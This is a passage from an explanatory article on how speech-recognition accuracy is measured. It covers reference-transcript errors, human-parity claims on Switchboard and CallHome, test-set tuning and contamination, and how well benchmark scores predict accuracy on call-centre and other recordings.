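People also write the reference transcript, and they can make mistakes. Zayats and colleagues report that 95 per cent of the differences between the LDC's careful transcripts were "judgment calls", which involved contractions, fast or unclear speech, or places where a speaker hesitated or started again. For example, if someone says "I I I", one transcriber may write three words and another two.

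Spelling can also affect the score. For a name that the CallHome reference spells "Bentsy", the scoring program counted seven errors against Microsoft's transcribers, who wrote "Bensi", and ten against IBM's best transcriber, who wrote "Benji". "Benji" may well be a mishearing, but "Bensi" could be another spelling of the same sound.

One solution is to accept a match with any of several reference transcripts. Cieri reports that scoring against five independent transcripts lowered the human error rate by 2.3 points. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (2024) applies the idea to English speech recognition, following earlier work on dialectal Arabic, where spelling varies much more.

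Another solution is to correct the reference transcript. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a professional linguist to check the Switchboard reference against the audio. The linguist could consult transcripts from four human transcription services but did not see any machine's output. Most of the changes were to contractions. A script supplied with the test had expanded every contraction, such as "I'm" to "I am", and the linguist restored whichever form the speaker had used.

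Faria and colleagues then rescored six recognisers, changing the scoring rules one step at a time. The table shows the results for a later IBM research system, for which IBM had published an error rate of 4.3 per cent, and for Microsoft's commercial Azure service:

| Scoring, with each change added to the last | IBM research system | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Official reference and rules | 4.63% | 8.62% |
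| Updated list of equivalent words | 4.39% | 7.95% |
| Corrected reference | 2.72% | 6.08% |
| Alternative forms allowed, such as "I'm" and "I am" | 2.63% | 5.79% |
| No penalty for leaving out "um", "uh-huh" and similar words | 2.37% | 4.54% |
| Each side of a call scored as one continuous text | 2.30% | 4.50% |

Correcting the reference lowered the error rates of all six recognisers by between 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points. This removed more than a third of the IBM system's errors remaining at that stage, but only about a seventh of the least accurate recogniser's. Faults in the reference therefore make up a larger share of measured errors as systems improve.

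### Did the IBM system beat people?

Faria and colleagues also sent the Switchboard calls to human transcription services. Under the final scoring rules, the two most accurate services had error rates of 4.33 and 4.84 per cent. The IBM system's error rate was 2.30 per cent, about half as high, and Faria and colleagues call this result "super-human".

The comparison was not entirely equal. The IBM system received calls that people had already divided into utterances, while the services received whole calls. The other five recognisers' error rates fell by 0.01 to 1.33 points when Faria and colleagues gave them the divided calls. The IBM system's lead over the better service was 2.03 points, so the divided calls probably don't explain all of it. IBM's researchers had also acknowledged that they tuned the system on the test set and that most of the speakers appeared in its training data. However,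 the linguist had seen the human services' transcripts, so any bias in the corrections probably favoured people.

The services were doing ordinary paid work, as Microsoft's vendor had done, and Faria and colleagues did not rescore the transcripts from IBM's more careful study. If the corrected reference lowered the 5.1 per cent error rate of the best transcriber in that study by as much as it lowered the machines' rates, the transcriber's rate would be roughly 2.7 to 3.4 per cent. The IBM system's rate at the same stage was 2.72 per cent, so its lead over a careful professional may have been small or nonexistent.

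This test also could not show that a machine is more accurate than the linguist who corrected the reference, because the scoring program counts the machine as wrong wherever the two disagree.

### Precision

Faria and colleagues propose a second measure, precision, which is the share of the words in a transcript that are correct:

precision = correct words / (correct words + wrong words + added words)

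The formula doesn't include missing words. This favours people, who tend to omit words they can't make out or that add little to the meaning, such as words repeated in a stutter.

Microsoft's October 2016 results show how much difference this can make. For every 100 words in the CallHome reference, the machine got 90.2 right, wrote 6.5 wrong words and added 1.4. The transcribers got 89.4 right, wrote 4.1 wrong words and added 0.7. The precision of each is then

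machine: 90.2 / (90.2 + 6.5 + 1.4) = 91.9 per cent

transcribers: 89.4 / (89.4 + 4.1 + 0.7) = 94.9 per cent

The machine and the transcribers had almost the same word error rate, but about 8 per cent of the words the machine wrote were errors, compared with 5 per cent of the words the transcribers wrote.

On Switchboard, the four human transcription services that Faria and colleagues tested had a precision between 97.2 and 97.5 per cent. The best commercial recogniser had a precision of only 96.4 per cent on whole calls, even though its word error rate of 4.50 per cent was lower than that of one of the two best services. The IBM system did better than all four services even on precision, the measure that most favours people, with 98.1 per cent.

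Precision is a poor measure on its own, because a transcriber could get a perfect score by writing down one correct word and stopping. One service's cheap "first draft" had a precision of 97.3 per cent but contained only 87.7 per cent of the words in the reference, though that transcript was harder to score because it didn't label the speakers. Precision may matter most for quoting a call, but omissions may matter more when searching hundreds of calls for a particular word.

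### Which parity claims hold?

The table compares machines with three human baselines. The first two rows use the original reference transcripts, and the last uses the corrected ones.

| Human baseline | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor (5.9% and 11.3%) | matched in 2016 (5.9%) | matched in 2016 (11.1%) |
| IBM's best transcriber (5.1% and 6.8%) | matched by Microsoft in 2017 (5.1%), beaten by IBM's later system (4.3%) | not matched by Microsoft's 2017 system (9.8%) |
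| Better service in Faria and colleagues' test (4.33%) | beaten by IBM's later system (2.30%) | not tested |

On Switchboard, speech recognition systems matched an ordinary transcription service, and later systems did clearly better. The claim that they matched a careful professional was premature in 2016 but reasonable by 2021, at least for a research system tuned to this test. On CallHome, Microsoft's system matched only transcribers working at normal speed on isolated utterances.

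Mansfield and colleagues' 2021 study of CallHome did not test a newer system. Speech recognition has improved since then, so a current system may have closed the gap. To match IBM's best transcriber, it would need to make about 650 fewer errors on the CallHome calls than Microsoft's 2017 system did.

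## Did the Switchboard test favour the machines?

Four features of the NIST 2000 test might have improved the machines' scores compared with other recordings, or given the machines an advantage over the people taking the same test. Most of the Switchboard speakers also appear in the training data, the training calls closely resemble the Switchboard calls, the audio comes already cut into utterances, and researchers had been working on the same small test for well over a decade.

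### Familiar voices

Of the 40 people who speak in the Switchboard half of the test, 36 also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues called this the biggest problem with the test, because IBM's acoustic models were very good at memorising speech patterns from training. They thought the overlap made recognisers look better than they were.

According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Transcripts* (2002), the 20 Switchboard conversations in the test were previously unreleased, so only the voices overlapped with the training data. A model could still benefit from that overlap. If one caller always pronounces "pen" like "pin", a model might learn the habit in training and use it when the same caller appears in the test. This would be a shortcut in the strict sense, since it would work on the test and fail on new speakers.

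Stolcke and Droppo checked for this by comparing average error rates on the two groups of speakers:

| | 36 familiar speakers | 4 new speakers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 5.9% | 7.5% | 1.6 points |
| Transcribers | 6.0% | 7.7% | 1.7 points |

The first row alone looks like evidence of memorised voices. But the transcribers had not trained on anybody's calls, and their error rate was also higher on the new speakers, by 28 per cent compared with the machine's 27 per cent. The four new speakers were probably just harder to understand. The check is clever because the transcribers provide a measure of difficulty that the overlap can't have affected. Subtracting their difference from the machine's gives an estimate of what familiarity was worth to the machine:

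(7.5 − 5.9) − (7.7 − 6.0) = −0.1 points

Stolcke and Droppo concluded that the overlap had no major effect. With only four new speakers, though, the estimate is very imprecise. The gap between the machine's and the transcribers' error rates varied from speaker to speaker with a standard deviation of roughly 2.65 points, as calculated earlier, so the standard error is about

2.65 × √(1/4 + 1/36) ≈ 1.4 points

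and the 95 per cent interval runs from about −2.8 to +2.6 points. Suppose that familiarity was really worth half a point. On new speakers only, the machine's overall error rate would then have been about 6.25 per cent instead of 5.8, which is worse than the transcribers' 5.9, and this check would almost certainly have missed it. Detecting an effect of that size would take around 200 speakers of each kind.

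An IBM experiment with a different purpose gives another hint. Saon and colleagues trained a network in a way that discouraged it from encoding who was speaking. If its performance on Switchboard had depended heavily on recognising familiar voices, its error rate should have risen. Instead, it fell from 7.7 to 7.6 per cent, and by 0.1 or 0.2 points on five other sets of calls. This is weak evidence, because the network still received a numerical summary of each voice as an input, and the researchers had improved other parts of the processing at the same time.

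Overlap can matter much more in other collections. *Robustness of end-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models* (2021) describes tests of Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser on German recordings. The researchers re-split the recordings so that no sentence occurred in both the training and test data, keeping the amount of data the same. Error rates rose sharply on every collection that had contained repeated sentences. Shared voices generally mattered less than shared sentences, but on a collection with very few voices, using different voices for training and testing raised the error rate above 70 per cent. Switchboard is less vulnerable to both kinds of overlap because its callers speak freely and its training data contains many voices.

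Newer speech collections still have sentences and speakers that appear in both training and test data. *Neyshekar* (2026), a collection of people reading Persian sentences aloud, has 62,279 clips but only 34,541 different sentences, and 63.8 per cent of the test clips have a transcript that also occurs in training. Its creators therefore released a separate test of 777 clips with new sentences. *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (2026) uses audiobook recordings in which 8 of the 316 training speakers also appear in the test. The researchers kept this overlap to make their results comparable with earlier ones. They argue that it can't lead to memorisation because no recording occurs in both parts, but IBM was worried about shared voices, which this argument doesn't address.

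### Similar calls

Of IBM's 1,975 hours of training audio, 262 came from Switchboard, 1,698 from Fisher (a later collection of similar calls between strangers) and only 15 from CallHome. Saon and colleagues argued that this mismatch helps to explain why machines did so much worse on CallHome. Comparing the machines with people should show whether they were right, but the answer depends on which people:

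| | Switchboard | CallHome | CallHome rate ÷ Switchboard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's machine | 5.8% | 11.0% | 1.9 |
| Microsoft's vendor | 5.9% | 11.3% | 1.9 |
| IBM's machine | 5.5% | 10.3% | 1.9 |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% | 1.3 |

Compared with Microsoft's vendor, the machines had no extra difficulty with CallHome. Xiong and colleagues concluded that it is harder for humans and machines alike, pointing to the informal speech and to the calls where several people share a telephone. But the machines did have extra difficulty when compared with IBM's transcriber. IBM's comparison is the better guide to how hard the words are to make out, because its transcribers could hear the surrounding conversation. The machines mostly worked without that context, so their extra difficulty could have come from the lack of context or from the mismatched training data.

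Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that the training data did matter. They trained the same type of network on 300 hours of speech, probably just the Switchboard calls, and on the full 2,000 hours. The additional data reduced the error rate on Switchboard from 7.7 to 6.6 per cent, about a seventh, and on CallHome from 17.0 to 12.5 per cent, about a quarter. The smaller training set was already fairly adequate for Switchboard, but more varied training data was needed for CallHome.

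It is legitimate to train a system on calls similar to those in the test. A company that wants to transcribe calls between strangers should train on such calls, and the Switchboard score is a fair estimate of how well its system would do. The score is misleading only if taken as an estimate for conversation in general.

### Ready-made utterances

A recogniser that captions a live call has to detect when someone is speaking. NIST's tests removed this task. *The 1997 Hub-5NE Evaluation Plan*, for a related test in languages other than English, says each system will receive the start and end time of every turn. Microsoft's researchers likewise split the 2000 recordings using a file from NIST. NIST (2000) scored the two halves of that test as 4,459 utterances with 42,993 words, an average of just under ten words per utterance.

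Faria and colleagues had 200 minutes of audio for the Switchboard half, counting each side of every call separately, and much of it was silence. The pre-cut utterances totalled 123 minutes. Cutting the calls up in advance lowered the error rate of Microsoft's commercial service by about half a percentage point, five times Microsoft's 2016 lead over its transcribers.

The transcribers received the same pieces, however, so the machine's lead did not come from having an easier task. Cutting up the calls is best described as simplifying the task. The machine learned no false rule from it, but the score is too optimistic for anyone who plans to feed the system whole calls.

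### A much-used test

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that error rates on Switchboard speech fell from 43 per cent in 1995 to 19.3 per cent in 2000 and 8.0 per cent in 2015. Much of this work used the same 40 test calls, or only the Switchboard half of them. Because so many teams chose their methods by the same test, the field as a whole could have tuned its systems to those calls.

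Microsoft's researchers avoided the most direct form of this problem by using calls from NIST's 2002 test to choose their settings. Tuning normally lowers a system's error rate on the data used for tuning, but Xiong and colleagues reported that their 2017 system had an error rate of 7.2 per cent on the 2002 calls and 5.1 per cent on the Switchboard calls from 2000. The 2000 calls were evidently easier for it.

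IBM tuned its later system, which reached an error rate of 4.3 per cent, on the test set. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) report that they repeatedly adjusted the settings used to produce transcripts, one at a time, to get the best results on the 2000 test. They say that this tuning and the familiar speakers may help explain why the system beat IBM's best transcriber, and that the human error rate may have been too high.

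To find out how much such tuning matters, one can look at calls that researchers haven't used for a long time. Saon and colleagues did this in 2017 "to allay fears" that they were overfitting. They added four sets of calls from 2002 to 2004 that had been out of use for more than a decade. Together these contain about 214,500 words from 408 speakers, five times as many words as the 2000 test. The table compares one of IBM's simpler networks with its full system:

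| | Switchboard 2000 | CallHome 2000 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2004 development set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler network | 8.0% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 11.6% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| Full system | 5.5% | 10.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Errors removed | 31% | 28% | 32% | 28% | 27% | 26% |

IBM's improvements removed about the same share of errors on the other calls as on the 2000 test. They would have helped much less on the other calls if they had merely exploited quirks of that test, so this progress was real. The simpler network was already much better on Switchboard than on the less-used calls, so this round of improvements did not create that gap. The gap could still reflect choices the field made in earlier years.

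Punctuation caused part of the gap. The newer reference transcripts had "T. V." where the older ones had "T V", and the scoring program counted the difference as an error. Removing the full stops lowered the last figure in the second row from 8.0 to 7.1 per cent, and the figures for 2003 and 2004 to 8.0 and 7.7. All four were still well above 5.5 per cent. Saon and colleagues considered the average over all six sets, about 8 per cent, a more realistic measure of their system than its Switchboard score.

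The less-used calls might just be harder. As with the four new speakers, people's error rates can help to settle this, and Tüske and colleagues quote figures from IBM's earlier work:

| Test | IBM's 2021 system | People |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard 2000 | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| CallHome 2000 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 2002 | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 2003 | 7.2% (Switchboard calls), 5.9% (Fisher calls) | 4.5% |
| 2004 | 5.2% | 4.7% |

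In 2017 IBM's researchers thought parity on CallHome was far off, but four years later their system equalled their best transcriber there, again with about 2,000 hours of training speech. However, the machine matched or beat people only on CallHome and Switchboard, the two halves of the test used to tune it. On the 2003 and 2004 calls, people made fewer errors than they had on Switchboard, while the machine made more. Since these calls were no harder for people, the Switchboard test seems to have favoured the machine.

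The size of the advantage is uncertain because the human figures may not all come from the same procedure. The 4.5 per cent figure for 2003, for example, matches one of the LDC's figures for disagreement between very careful transcripts. If the figures are comparable, the machine was 0.8 points ahead of people on Switchboard and 0.5 points behind on the 2004 calls, a difference of 1.3 points.

Tuning the settings on the test probably accounts for little of this. On Switchboard calls from a 2001 test, which the researchers had not used for tuning, the system's error rate was 4.6 per cent, only 0.3 points higher. On calls in the same test from two later phases of the Switchboard project, it was 5.5 and 9.0 per cent. The system did best on calls from the collection that supplied part of its training data. This fits IBM's explanation of familiar speakers, but also the simpler explanation that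 the callers, topics and telephone lines were much the same.

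## Does accuracy on speech benchmarks carry over to other recordings?

Training on speech similar to the test recordings seems to matter even more for tests of read speech than for Switchboard. The most widely used test of read speech is LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks. It has two test sets, "clean" and the harder "other".

In 2015, a year before Microsoft's announcement, *Deep Speech 2* (2015) reported human-level accuracy on read speech for a recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu. The table gives some of its word error rates:

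| Test | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper sentences, quiet room (1992 test) | 3.60% | 5.03% |
| LibriSpeech clean | 5.33% | 5.83% |
| LibriSpeech other | 13.25% | 12.69% |
| Newspaper sentences, read in buses, cafés and other noisy places | 21.79% | 11.84% |

The human transcribers were crowd workers, who spent about 27 seconds on a typical five-second clip, roughly the pace of the Linguistic Data Consortium's quick transcription. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the researchers counted only the better transcript. This made the human score better than a typical worker's, though careful professionals might have done better still.

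The researchers suspected that a general-purpose system had little room left to improve on clean read speech. But *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, reports that the best published error rate on LibriSpeech clean was 1.4 per cent by 2022, about a quarter of the human rate in the table. Yet on other recordings, models trained on LibriSpeech still made roughly twice as many errors as a person did.

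### One test, two abilities

Radford and colleagues think much of this contradiction comes from a difference in preparation. A person who transcribes LibriSpeech has usually had little or no practice on that collection, so the human score measures how well someone handles an unfamiliar kind of recording (out-of-distribution performance). A model has usually trained on hundreds of hours of the same collection, with transcripts in the same style, so its score measures how well it handles more recordings of the kind it trained on (in-distribution performance).

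The contrast is a little less sharp for Switchboard, because IBM's transcribers had at least learned the conventions of the reference transcripts.

Radford and colleagues used Whisper to test the explanation. They trained it on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet, then tested it on standard datasets without using the training portion of any of them. If the explanation is right, Whisper's results should be more like a person's, with an ordinary score on LibriSpeech and a smaller drop in accuracy on other datasets.

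To measure this they used effective robustness, the measure that grew out of the work on ImageNet. In terms of error rates,

effective robustness = E(r) − e

Here r is the model's error rate on the reference dataset, E(r) is the expected average error rate on other datasets for a model with that r, and e is the model's actual average error rate on those datasets. Researchers normally estimate E from the results of many models.

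A matched pair makes the idea concrete. Whisper's largest version and wav2vec 2.0, a model trained on LibriSpeech, both had an error rate of 2.7 per cent on LibriSpeech clean:

| Test | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| LibriSpeech other | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Common Voice (volunteers reading sentences) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Switchboard | 28.3% | 13.8% |
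| CallHome | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Average of all 13 tests except LibriSpeech clean | 29.3% | 12.8% |

If wav2vec 2.0 is the only guide to what a LibriSpeech score of 2.7 per cent predicts, then E(2.7) is 29.3, and Whisper's effective robustness is

29.3 − 12.8 = 16.5 points

The two models' error rates were only a percentage point apart on LibriSpeech other, which comes from the same source as wav2vec's training data. Whisper's smallest version had an error rate of 6.7 per cent on LibriSpeech clean, but on the other datasets it was about as accurate as the best model trained on LibriSpeech. A developer could not have used those two models' LibriSpeech scores to tell how they would compare on other recordings.

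Whisper was trained on several hundred times as much transcribed speech, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the variety of its training data from the effect of the amount. The scoring may also have helped Whisper. Radford and colleagues wrote their text-normalising program by looking for harmless differences in style that counted against Whisper, and on several datasets the program cut error rates by up to half. They used it for both models, but warn that it could favour Whisper's style.

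Another of their experiments avoids the scoring problem. They added pub noise to LibriSpeech recordings, which left the words and reference transcripts unchanged. Many of the 14 other models did better than Whisper when the noise was faint, but all 14 did worse than Whisper when it was loud. Twelve of them had trained mainly or entirely on LibriSpeech.

The paper also reports that Whisper roughly matched human accuracy and robustness across datasets, but it compared Whisper with only one person. Another listener could have given a different result, as the differences between IBM's three transcribers suggest.

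A model with high effective robustness isn't the best choice for every job. Whisper's error rate of 13.8 per cent on Switchboard is more than twice the 5.8 per cent of Microsoft's 2016 system, which was trained on similar calls. The scoring rules differed, so the true gap is uncertain, but training on a particular kind of speech clearly helps a system transcribe it.

### Real calls to businesses

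Companies that want to transcribe customer calls usually buy a general-purpose service. Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020), in *WER we are and WER we think we are*, tested three such services on 50 call-centre conversations about travel bookings, finance, insurance and telecommunications. They also ran the services on the NIST 2000 test:

| | Switchboard | CallHome | Call centre |
|---|---|---|---|
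| Best published results | about 5% | about 9% | – |
| Service 1 | 11.6% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| Service 2 | 11.5% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| Service 3 | 10.2% | 15.9% | 16.5% |

Szymański and colleagues concluded that the field grossly overestimates the accuracy of speech recognition. The gap between error rates of 5 per cent and 16.5 per cent or more has two parts with different causes. About half of it appears on Switchboard itself, where the services made roughly twice as many errors as the best research systems on the same recordings, so harder recordings can't explain that part.

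The remaining 6 to 8 points appear when the same services move from Switchboard to the call centre. All three services had nearly the same error rate on CallHome as on the business calls, with a difference of at most 0.7 points. The CallHome results would therefore have been a good predictor of performance on the business calls, which makes the old benchmark more useful than the paper's conclusion suggests. The headlines, however, came from the Switchboard half of the test, which was a poor predictor.

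Szymański and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap on Switchboard. The first is that the services received five-minute stretches of audio, not separate utterances, and so had to detect where the speech was. The second is that research systems tend to use a language model built from the benchmark's own training transcripts, while a commercial service needs one that suits every customer. The first explanation probably accounts for only part of the gap, since supplying separate utterances made a difference of at most 1.33 points in Faria and colleagues' tests. Nobody has tested the second on these services.

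Scoring is a third possible explanation, which the paper doesn't discuss. The paper used NIST's standard scoring program, and the rescored Switchboard results described earlier show that a corrected reference transcript and more lenient rules can nearly halve a commercial service's error rate. Research teams, unlike the commercial services, had spent years fitting their output to this test's conventions.

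The study also can't be repeated, because the recordings are private and, for legal reasons, the paper doesn't name the services or the company or companies whose calls it used. The recordings contain only 2.2 hours of speech. They have no human error rate, so it isn't clear how much of the extra difficulty people would also have had.

### Newly recorded calls

A more recent dataset removes some of these doubts. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) describes 129 hours of recordings in which 156 people with fourteen accents acted out unscripted calls between customers and agents. None of the speech was public before the researchers tested twelve models on it. They named the models and released the recordings.

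Their results can be set beside those on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, describe how it works. In March 2026 it covered 86 systems and ranked them by their average error rate on eight public English tests, which include both halves of LibriSpeech but neither Switchboard nor CallHome. The best average was 5.42 per cent. These are the figures for six models that appear in both studies:

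| Model | Average on public tests | New call-centre recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 5.76% | 7.9% |
| Granite Speech 3.3 8B | 5.76% | 10.5% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 6.02% | 9.2% |
| Parakeet v2 | 6.05% | 9.2% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 10.7% |

Error rates were 2 to 5 points higher on the new calls. Qwen3-ASR and Granite, another matched pair, have the same public average but differ by 2.6 points on the new recordings. That is enough to matter to a buyer, though far less than the 16.5 points between wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. The differences may have shrunk because most leading models no longer depend on a single collection of audiobooks.

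Much of the increase seems to come from the range of accents. Qwen3-ASR had an error rate of only 5.0 per cent on speakers with a General American accent, even when a program rather than a person split the audio. Other accents can cause far larger increases. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that two large models had error rates of about 38 per cent on newly collected speech, compared with 2 to 3 per cent on LibriSpeech. However, the LibriSpeech figures came from the models' developers, who may have prepared and scored the text differently.

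Beck and colleagues also show that the effect of segmentation depends heavily on the model. When they cut the calls into fixed 30-second pieces instead of using human-marked utterances, Whisper Large v3's error rate rose from 10.7 to 42.9 per cent, while Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's fell slightly, from 7.9 to 7.8. Whisper's own method for long recordings moves its 30-second window according to where the model predicts each phrase ends, so fixed pieces are an unfair test of its abilities, but the result is still relevant to anyone who uses Whisper with fixed pieces.

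### Private test sets

Developers can train on a public test, or on speech chosen to resemble it. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) therefore announced eleven private test sets of read and conversational English from the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI. Developers submit a model and receive only broad averages of its scores, so they can't tune it to one company's recordings or one accent.

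Appen (2026) gives the scores of the three leading systems on the private sets. All three had higher error rates there than on the public tests:

| System | Public average | Private average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 5.76% | 8.46% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 6.21% | 8.81% |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 5.47% | 9.12% |

The private recordings may be harder, so the difference is not a reliable measure of cheating or overfitting. Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) includes another private test, made up of 469 unpublished recordings of people reading out requests they might make to a voice assistant. The best system had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on this test. Universal-3 Pro had a rate of 2.3 per cent, compared with 8.81 per cent on Hugging Face's private sets. Whether people were reading or conversing probably affected error rates more than whether the test was secret.

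Changes in rank are better evidence of inflated scores than higher error rates, because a harder test should raise every system's error rate. When Hugging Face includes the private sets in the overall average, Zoom's system moves from fourth to first and the previous leader drops to second. Appen says such shifts suggest that some public scores overstate how well models generalise. A drop of one place is weak evidence for that, and Appen has a commercial interest in private data.

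Both companies that supplied the private test recordings also sell training data to developers of speech recognisers, so a model trained on similar recordings from the same company could have an advantage on the private tests. Hugging Face acknowledges this. It asked the companies not to give the test recordings to clients, used two suppliers so that neither would dominate, and left the private sets out of the default ranking.

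### Have models seen the answers?

Researchers have documented contamination of public speech tests, at least in written form. Many recent recognisers contain a large language model that may have been trained on the test sentences before it was connected to audio. The text of LibriSpeech's audiobooks comes from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and many Common Voice sentences come from Wikipedia. Both are standard sources of training text.

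Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, searched the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. It contained the source books for 6,873 of the 11,126 utterances (62 per cent) in LibriSpeech's development and test sets. It also contained 10,388 of 32,796 Common Voice utterances (32 per cent) word for word.

To find out whether this matters, they trained two language models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in whether the training text included 82 books used in LibriSpeech's evaluation sets. They then built a speech recogniser around each. The table shows how the error rate changed, in percentage points, when the language model had read the books:

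| LibriSpeech set | Sentences from those books | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Development, clean | +0.18 | −0.51 |
| Development, other | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| Test, clean | −0.44 | −0.35 |
| Test, other | +0.12 | +0.01 |

The average improvement was slightly larger on the sentences the model had not been trained on (0.31 points, second column) than on those it had (0.18 points, first column). If training on the answers had helped, only the first column should show clear improvements. The contaminated recogniser assigned higher probabilities to the sentences it had been trained on, but the increase was apparently too small to change which transcript it chose. A larger language model, or one trained on the books many times, might show a stronger effect.

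This experiment covers only text. A model trained on the test recordings with their transcripts could gain much more. Outsiders often can't check whether a model was trained this way, because many developers don't fully disclose their training data. Srivastav and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the leaderboard is free of contamination.

### Reproducing mistakes in the reference

The clearest evidence that some current recognisers use shortcuts comes from errors in the reference transcripts. A system that transcribes what the speaker said should disagree with the reference wherever the reference is wrong. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) looked for systems that match the reference even where it is wrong.

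The researchers used VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches that is one of the leaderboard's eight public tests. They ran four recognisers on the speeches and counted a probable mistake in the reference transcript wherever all four disagreed with it in the same way. In the portion that people had also checked, people had made 93 per cent of the corrections that the recognisers suggested. The recognisers found probable mistakes in 40 per cent of the clips, affecting about 3 per cent of the words.

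In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird tested eleven open models. The six with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli reproduced 18 to 30 per cent of these mistakes in the reference transcripts, while the other five reproduced no more than 10 per cent. In one example, a speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference leaves out "Thank you", and the same six models left it out too. When a synthetic voice unconnected with the European Parliament spoke the sentence, all eleven models included "Thank you".

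So the six could recognise the words, but something about the original recordings led them to write different ones. Adding sound to the end of a clip gives more direct evidence. When eight seconds of unrelated conversation were added, the share of mistakes that Cohere's Transcribe reproduced fell from 30 to 6 per cent, while eight seconds of another VoxPopuli speech made no difference. Since the speech being transcribed was the same in both cases, the model was apparently using the general sound of the recording as a cue to which transcription habits would score well.

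In another test, Lebryk and colleagues silenced numbers in the recordings. Some of the top models still produced the missing number in about 40 per cent of LibriSpeech cases. Context explains some of this, since a listener might guess the year in a sentence about a budget. But on VoxPopuli, Cohere's model and Canary-Qwen recovered significantly more numbers from the original recordings than from synthetic versions that used the same sentences but a newer parliamentary speaker's voice.

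Familiar speakers, the main worry about Switchboard, don't seem to be why the models reproduce mistakes. In the common version of VoxPopuli, 40 per cent of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the six models reproduced mistakes no more often for those speakers (22 per cent) than for the others (26 per cent). On speeches from June 2026, after all the models had finished training, five of the six reproduced fewer mistakes than on the original test. Lebryk and colleagues don't know why the models reproduce mistakes. Leaked test data could be the cause, and so could repeatedly choosing the version of a model that scores best on the benchmark.

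The effect on the scores is small but not negligible. A model that reproduces 30 per cent of the mistakes instead of 2 per cent, the lowest rate in the study, gains about

(0.30 − 0.02) × 3 ≈ 0.8 points

on VoxPopuli. The six models' error rates there were 5.4 to 5.8 per cent and the others' were at least 6.5, so the habit could account for much of their lead on that test. Spread over the leaderboard's eight tests, it is worth about 0.1 points. In March 2026 only 0.05 points separated the first system from the second, so reproducing mistakes could decide the order at the top. It is far too small to explain why error rates rise by 2 to 5 points on new call-centre recordings.

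## Where do speech recognisers match people now, and where do they not?

People may also find new recordings harder, so only tests of people and machines on the same audio can show which is ahead. Such tests lag behind the technology, and those described below all used recognisers built on models from 2025 or earlier. A test of eleven systems in October and November 2026 included current services from OpenAI and Google but had no human listeners.

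### Clear speech

On American religious radio, a widely used open recogniser's transcripts differed from human ones twice as much as two human transcripts differed from each other. Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues (2026), in *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings*, used Whisper large-v3-turbo to transcribe about 172,000 hours of broadcasts. Compared with human transcripts of 599 clips, its output had a word error rate of 5.14 per cent. For 100 of those clips they also had a second, independent human transcript, and the two human versions differed by 2.57 per cent.

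Bestvater and colleagues call the gap modest, but it is probably larger than it looks. The 2.57 per cent includes both people's mistakes. If they made equally many, and never in the same place, each had an error rate of about

2.57 / 2 ≈ 1.3 per cent

The machine's 5.14 per cent error rate includes mistakes in the human reference. Without those mistakes, it would be about 3.9 per cent, three times the human rate. This is a rough estimate, because the 100 clips may have been easier than the rest and some differences were probably matters of style.

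The machine did best on scripted material. Its error rate was 3.87 per cent on sermons, compared with 7.55 per cent on programmes with callers. There are no separate human error rates for these categories, so programmes with callers may have been harder for people to transcribe too.

The gap between machines and people was smaller in an older comparison. In 2022, OpenAI sent 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings to four human transcription services, which beat Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point. A fifth service, whose transcribers had help from software, beat Whisper by 1.15 points. As with the telephone calls, the size of the gap may depend on how carefully the people worked.

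### Background noise

Recent recognisers can do much better than ordinary listeners when there is noise. de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people to transcribe English sentences, some clean and some mixed with noise that was at times slightly louder than the voice. The listeners could pause and replay the recordings. These are the word error rates:

| | Clean | Noisy |
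|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| Parakeet v2 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.9% | 29.8% |

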